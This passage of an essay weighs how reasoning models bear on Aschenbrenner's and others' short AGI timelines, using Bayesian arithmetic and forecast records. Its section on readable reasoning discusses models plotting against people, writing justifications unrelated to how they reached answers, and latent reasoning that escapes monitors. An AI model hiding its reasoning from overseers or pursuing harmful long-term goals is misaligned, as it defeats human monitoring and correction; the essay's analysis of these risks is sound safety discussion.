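Developers can also use a model's long reasoning to train the next one. Ord explains this with AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind began with an untrained network, had it play 25,000 games with the help of search, and trained it to choose the moves that search had found. The improved network played the next 25,000 games, and so on for about 1,160 rounds. Within 72 hours it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level even without search, because training had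 put much of the benefit of searching into the network.

If this works for language models, the consequences reverse. The developer pays for the thinking once, during training, and the finished model is cheap to run. The developer can run many copies on the day training finishes, and the weights are worth stealing because they contain the results of that thinking. Aschenbrenner's count and his security plan both look better in this case.

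In a comment on Kidd's post, the writer Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data. When o1 solves a hard problem, the developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. Gwern thought this could reduce the cost of deployment from 1,000 times the original to 100 times, then 10, and eventually to less than the original. He also expected the gains from search on a fixed model to come quickly and then level off, so developers would get more by using search to build a better model.

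Ord is more doubtful because the process might stop improving early or need years of engineering. He thinks the lack of a known success with language models by October 2025 should give people pause. Models have since become much better at answering without written reasoning, as Gwern's account would predict, but better pretraining could also explain the improvement.

This route would also make progress harder to see. The compute a developer uses this way counts towards the threshold in the EU's rules, but Ord notes that oversight begins only when the developer puts the model on the European market, so a company could get far ahead in private. He suggests requiring companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them. These disclosures would also help the government in Aschenbrenner's plan, which he wants to act a couple of years before the rapid progress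 starts.

### Reasoning that people can read

Aschenbrenner thought developers might reach AGI with systems that reason in English, which would let people read their reasoning and catch a system that was plotting against them. He called this direction "criminally underrated" and suggested, as a possible red line, that a model's reasoning must always remain legible (people can understand it) and faithful (it reflects how the model reached its answer).

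He also saw how it could fail. Reinforcement learning might turn the text into a private shorthand, and models sometimes write a justification that has little to do with how they got the answer. He expected the systems at the end of the period of rapid progress to stop thinking in words altogether, since internal calculation would be more efficient. Kidd had the same hope, on the same condition. He cited Coconut, a method from Meta that lets a model reason without putting its intermediate steps into words, and thought that using it in leading models could be a tremendous mistake. Since OpenAI didn't show users o1's reasoning, he doubted that outsiders would know if a company had adopted such a method.

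In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its models' written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring. Aschenbrenner had expected readable reasoning to help with the first AGIs, so that premise is weakening at about the time he planned to rely on it.

Aschenbrenner also advised developers to put off long-horizon, outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model only for the final result of a long task, for as long as possible, because it could teach a model to pursue harmful long-term goals. But he expected reinforcement learning to teach models to work for longer, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to do so by rewarding correct final answers. Those tasks were much shorter than the ones he worried about, but developers now want models that work for days. Outcome-based training on longer tasks is a natural way to get there, and he did not say how developers could do it without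 the training he warned against.

Kidd made a related mistake. He first thought that training a model's chain of thought would mean rewarding good steps, which he considered safer than rewarding results. He later withdrew this in an added note, saying that more such training would be bad for safety.

### What this does to the rest of the plan

Inference-time scaling barely affects Aschenbrenner's case for a government project. He bases it on military power, espionage and the danger of leaving a company's chief executive in command of superintelligence, and none of these depends on how much an answer costs. But control would be harder in practice. Ord expects more companies to be able to supply the compute for inference, so a government would find it harder to follow AI development by watching the largest data centres or checking who rents chips.

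The lead over China comes to depend more on chips and electricity and less on secrets. This supports Aschenbrenner's call to build data centres in the United States and allied countries. But it also makes the lead harder to hold, because he thought China could build power stations faster. Kidd adds that export controls designed around training chips would have to change if companies start using different chips to run models.

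Inference scaling probably hurts plans for automated alignment research the most. If early systems are expensive to run, people would have more time to study them, but there would also be fewer copies to do the safety work. Aschenbrenner says developers might have to use as much compute to monitor the models as to run them, which would halve the remaining number of copies. Longer thinking also helps most where a program can check the answer. A researcher trying to make a model more capable can often measure success on a benchmark, but one trying to find out whether a model is honest usually can't. Aschenbrenner worried that alignment would be harder to automate for this reason. He wanted laboratories to be ready to commit a large fraction of their compute to alignment, and inference scaling makes that commitment more necessary and more expensive.

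## How much credit the record earns for short-timeline plans

Aschenbrenner's plan rests on his forecast date for AGI and on his views about governments, rivals and alignment. The arrival of reasoning models might support the plan by making AGI more likely to be near, or by showing that he has good judgement. These need separate assessments, because reasoning models could make near-term AGI more likely whether or not he predicted them.

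### Why it can matter that a claim came first

Philosophers have long argued about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory came first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Whewell thought in the 1840s that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes explained why both positions have some appeal. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, which adds to the support the data provide. If the hypothesis was only a guess, there is no such reason, and it gains nothing from having come first.

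Philosophers call the modern version of this view weak predictivism. It holds that an early date matters only as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method in Maher's coin-toss case. In an example from Hitchcock and Sober, successful prediction is a sign that a theory is not overfitted. Two scientists, Penny and Annie, end up with the same data. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before building hers. Annie may have fitted her theory to measurement errors, but Penny's success is evidence that she didn't do so with hers.

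Hitchcock and Sober measure the danger with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

expected accuracy on new data ≈ log-likelihood of the best fit − k

A theory's score is its log-likelihood, which measures how well it fits the known data, minus k, the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose Annie's theory has a log-likelihood of −15 and 9 parameters, and Penny's has −20 and 2. Annie's fits the known data better, but it scores −24 and Penny's scores −22, so Penny's is the better guide to new data. Anyone who can inspect both theories and calculate their scores doesn't need to know which results each one predicted in advance, but that information matters when the theories' workings are hidden.

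Much of a timeline forecast is hidden in this way. Aschenbrenner published his arithmetic for compute, but "unhobbling" works like an adjustable parameter, since a reader can set it to whatever improvement occurred. The philosopher John Worrall gives the example of physicists who pass sodium light through two slits and calculate its wavelength from the resulting pattern. The calculation assumes that light is a wave, so it gives no new support to that assumption. Similarly, someone who already believed in unhobbling could learn from o1 which kind came next, but would have little new reason to expect another.

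Fitting a claim to known data can also be sound. If someone repeatedly draws a ticket from an urn, putting it back each time, and 30% of the draws are black, they should conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes asking how likely a claim would have been to pass its test if it were false. By this standard, the exchange rates that researchers measured after o1 are good evidence, because they could have come out much higher or lower.

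### An illustrative calculation

To decide how far o1 should raise the probability of short timelines, a forecaster needs to compare two worlds. In one, AGI is about five years away, and in the other it is much further off. The question is how much more likely a general method for scaling inference was to appear by September 2024 in the first world than in the second. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

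new odds = old odds × P(event | short timelines) / P(event | long timelines)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% chance of short timelines, or odds of 1 to 3. If the event had a probability of 0.5 under short timelines and 0.2 under long ones, the likelihood ratio is 2.5. The odds become 2.5 to 3, and the chance of short timelines rises to about 45%. If the event instead had a probability of 0.4 under long timelines, the ratio is only 1.25, and the chance rises to about 29%.

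| Starting probability | Result with a ratio of 1.25 | Result with a ratio of 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 22% |
| 25% | 29% | 45% |
| 50% | 56% | 71% |

The rows cover roughly the range of published opinion before o1. In January 2024, Irpan (2024), a machine-learning researcher, put the chance of AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work at 10% by 2028 and 25% by 2035. At about the same time, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. A 25% chance within five years therefore falls between these two forecasts.

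The figure of 0.5 is probably generous. Someone who expected AGI within five years should have expected the missing pieces to arrive quickly, which supports a high number. But Aschenbrenner's range for unlocking the test-time compute overhang began in December 2024, three months after the event, so he would presumably have put the chance of it happening by September well below half. Other people with short timelines thought pretraining would be enough, and they had no reason to expect a reasoning method by any date. If the figure was 0.3 under short timelines and 0.2 under long ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the result is 33%.

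A probability of 0.2 under long timelines suits people who thought the research problem was very hard, as Brown did in 2021 and Chollet did in June 2024. A higher number suits people who had other reasons for a long timeline, such as models' inability to learn on the job. By mid-2024 there were strong pretrained models to build on, Epoch AI had published estimates of the gain, and Brown had spent a year at OpenAI looking for a method. All of that was true whether or not AGI was near, so a figure closer to 0.4 seems more reasonable. That makes o1 modest evidence for short timelines, enough to raise a starting probability of 25% by a few percentage points, or perhaps ten.

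An assessment that counts o1 in favor of short-timeline plans must also count what happened in 2025. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, January 2026) describes a hope that training on checkable subjects such as mathematics would also make models good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. That mostly did not happen during 2025. One senior employee at an AI company lengthened his timeline as a result, telling Wiblin that it ruled out one route to very fast progress.

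If such a disappointment had a probability of 0.4 under short timelines and 0.6 under long ones, again only for illustration, the ratio of two-thirds would lower 45% to 36% and 29% to 22%. In the second case, the forecaster would be slightly less confident in short timelines than before o1. One later result can therefore easily cancel the whole effect of o1. Progress since o1 points the other way, so these figures are not a current estimate.

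### Judging the forecaster

The other question is whether someone who predicted inference scaling has a method that will work again, and it has a separate likelihood ratio. If a forecaster with good judgement would make a correct prediction of this kind half the time, and one with ordinary judgement a tenth of the time, then a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the forecaster has good judgement by 5.

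Inside knowledge reduces that ratio. Someone with ordinary judgement who had recently worked at OpenAI might make the same call 30% of the time, because colleagues had already told them what was promising. The ratio would then fall to 1.7. This discount applies to Aschenbrenner, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how large it should be.

A long list of guesses also reduces the credit if people count only the successes. A forecaster with ordinary judgement who makes five independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, has a 41% chance of at least one hit. A forecaster with good judgement, whose guesses each have a 50% chance, has a 97% chance of at least one. A hit somewhere on the list therefore favours good judgement by a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 5. The statistician Leslie Kish described the same problem in 1959. Researchers had compared many experiences in infancy, such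 as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. They found some strong correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance.

The remedy is to grade the whole list. With the same probabilities, one hit out of five would give a ratio of about 0.5, which counts against the forecaster. Two hits would give 4.3, and three would give 39. But the result depends heavily on how hard the guesses were. If an ordinary forecaster would get each one right 30% of the time, two hits out of five give a ratio of about 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

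Aschenbrenner's list of expected improvements, with about two clear successes out of five, is probably close to that last case, so he earns little credit for the list as a whole. He deserves more for the overhang passage because it was much more specific. The philosopher Eric Barnes argues that a prediction counts for more when its author endorses it more strongly, so Aschenbrenner's repeated hedging reduces that credit somewhat.

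Kokotajlo published his story about 2026 in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so inside knowledge explains less of his success. But the story is less precise than the overhang passage. He and Aschenbrenner both deserve some trust about what AI systems will be able to do, but neither deserves the credit due to someone who had named the method, the size and the date without inside help.

### How forecasters moved after o1 and o3

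A forecaster who had fully expected reasoning models should have changed their timeline very little when the models arrived. Forecasts published over the next two years allow a partial check. Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave median dates for AGI. The other figures come from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many users.

| Forecast | Before o1 | December 2024 to April 2025 | Latest figure in 2026 |
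| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 (January 2024) | 2027, then 2028 | December 2030 (January) |
| Lifland, AGI | 2035 (mid-2024) | 2032, then 2031 | January 2035 (January) |
| Metaculus, first general AI | – | July 2031 | October 2032 (July) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | – | October 2026 | August 2028 (July) |

Kokotajlo's median date did not get earlier after o1 and o3. It last changed substantially in late 2022, when he moved it from 2029 to 2027. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument about the gap between passing benchmarks and doing real work, though he suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had also influenced him. Someone who expected inference scaling should behave roughly this way, but the record also suggests that his date never depended much on inference scaling.

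Lifland's median moved three years earlier in the second half of 2024, which is more consistent with his having been surprised. But in December he attributed the change to early results from a timelines model and better scores than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. He did not mention o1. By November 2025 his median was back at 2035, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

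Of the people discussed here, Brown changed his mind the most, and he had dropped his long timeline by December 2024. According to TubeGraph's summary, he reasoned that there was room left to scale because people would pay millions of dollars for an answer to some important problems, about eight orders of magnitude more than a ChatGPT query cost.

Six months later, Brown told Latent Space about a difficulty with using that room to scale inference. When a model takes three weeks to answer, researchers need at least three weeks to test it. They can run some experiments in parallel, but many depend on earlier results, and only about 17 three-week experiments fit in sequence in a year. Although inference scaling had shortened his own timeline, Brown called this the strongest case for long timelines.

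In the winter after o1, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 14 October 2026, a little under two years away, with 1,581 forecasters. The milestone is fairly modest, combining a conversation test with language puzzles, school mathematics and an Atari game. By 26 July 2026 the median had moved to 23 August 2028, a little over two years away. On this measure, forecasters thought weakly general AI was no closer after almost two years of reasoning models.

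Wiblin reports that the forecast date for a stronger system also moved later during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033. One reason he gives is that developers could increase thinking time so fast only because they had started from almost nothing. Going from no thinking to a minute was feasible, but there aren't enough chips to give every ordinary question ten minutes or a hundred. If that is right, forecasters should treat much of the gain as a one-time event instead of extending it into 2027.

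Opinion then changed again. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls his previous video perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. Programmers had begun leaving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to work alone for 10 or 20 hours at a time. He attributes this to more scaling and reinforcement learning, which made each step reliable enough for long tasks, rather than to any solution to the problems sceptics had emphasised. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for a system that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

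It is hard to treat o1 as a decisive result because well-informed people shortened their timelines, lengthened them and shortened them again within about eighteen months, usually by one to four years. They were mostly reacting to how well the new training carried over to real work, which hardly anyone had forecast before o1.

### From a forecast to a plan

Evidence for one claim supports another only if the two are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sentence saying that the sun is made of helium, that 3 August 2017 falls on a Thursday, and that 17 is a prime number. Checking a calendar confirms the claim about the date but gives no reason to believe the one about the sun.

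The overhang prediction bears on some parts of a transition plan but not others. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on AGI coming soon, AI systems being able to do alignment research that people can check, the American government running a project competently, and China staying far enough behind to accept a deal. Barnes argues that a successful prediction confirms the background beliefs that led to it. The overhang prediction came from the belief that a pretrained model has most of the ability it needs and lacks a few skills for using it. That belief also bears on how soon AI could automate research, but not on whether officials would manage the technology better than companies or whether a rival would accept terms.

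As a rough calculation, suppose each of the other three claims has a 50% chance of being true if AGI comes soon, and that they are independent. The chance that all three hold is then 12.5%. With a 25% chance of short timelines, all four assumptions have about a 3% chance of being right. The most favourable reading of o1 puts the chance of short timelines at 45%, which raises this to just under 6%. Leaving the timeline at 25% and raising each of the other three claims from 50% to 60% gives 5.4%. Modest evidence about governments, rivals and alignment would therefore strengthen the case for the plan about as much as settling the argument over o1.

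Planning for short timelines still makes sense. Governments prepare for many unlikely events, and a 25% chance of AGI within five years would be reason enough to prepare even if o1 had never come out. Raising that probability to 45% barely strengthens the case for cheap measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as protecting model weights. The probability matters more for measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as merging the leading companies into a government project. The case for those measures also depends on the other assumptions, which get almost no support from o1.

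Plans written after o1-preview came out in September 2024 earn no credit for predicting inference scaling. The best known is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI companies automate their own research. It has influenced many proposals about what to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the project began in the summer of 2024, so some of the thinking may be older than o1. But the scenario was published seven months after o1-preview, when everyone in the field knew about reasoning models. A reader can credit Kokotajlo's judgement for his 2021 story and trust *AI 2027* a little more because of it, but the scenario itself earns no credit for that prediction.

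Even that kind of trust has limits, because a good record on one question did not prevent a large error on a closely related one. Wiblin notes that the group's first model left out how research ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and that including this moved their dates one to two years later. *AI 2027* can earn credit of its own for the years it describes, and the AI Futures Project helped by publishing a grading of its own predictions for 2025 in February 2026. In July it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that also needs evidence about more than timelines.

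### What would settle the dispute

The arguments about who predicted o1 continue because nobody asked enough people beforehand. If someone had surveyed people with short and long timelines in June 2024 on how likely general inference scaling was within three months or three years, the illustrative 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 would be rough measurements instead of guesses.

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions about the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The model reportedly scored 24% on the FrontierMath problems, where the previous best was 2%. That was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

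Most respondents to Epoch AI's survey had short timelines, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet even this group, asked more than two months after o1-preview, underestimated what reasoning models would do next. The final results hide this because many respondents had seen o3 before they made their forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, close to the actual score of 40.7%.

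Epoch AI also compared people who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups forecast about equally well, and the small difference in favour of longer timelines was not statistically significant. Epoch points out that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean, so more benchmark questions would do little to separate their views.

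Questions about practical effects should do better, because the two sides expect different effects and past forecasts of them have been poor. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

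The most useful questions would also describe the next change by its results, since nobody can be sure which method will produce it. Continual learning, a model's ability to keep improving at a job as a new employee does, is a good candidate because many sceptics treat it as the main obstacle. A forecaster could state the probability that, by a fixed date, a model will do a named job measurably better after three months than in its first week, without anyone retraining it from scratch. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* similarly sets out a slow and a fast scenario and lists early signs that would show which is happening.

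One such question would not be enough. If each independent event had a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favour of short timelines, four events would raise someone's probability of short timelines from 25% to just over 90%. At a ratio of 1.25, the same rise would take about fifteen events. Forecasters would have to record their probabilities before each event and report the events that went against them.
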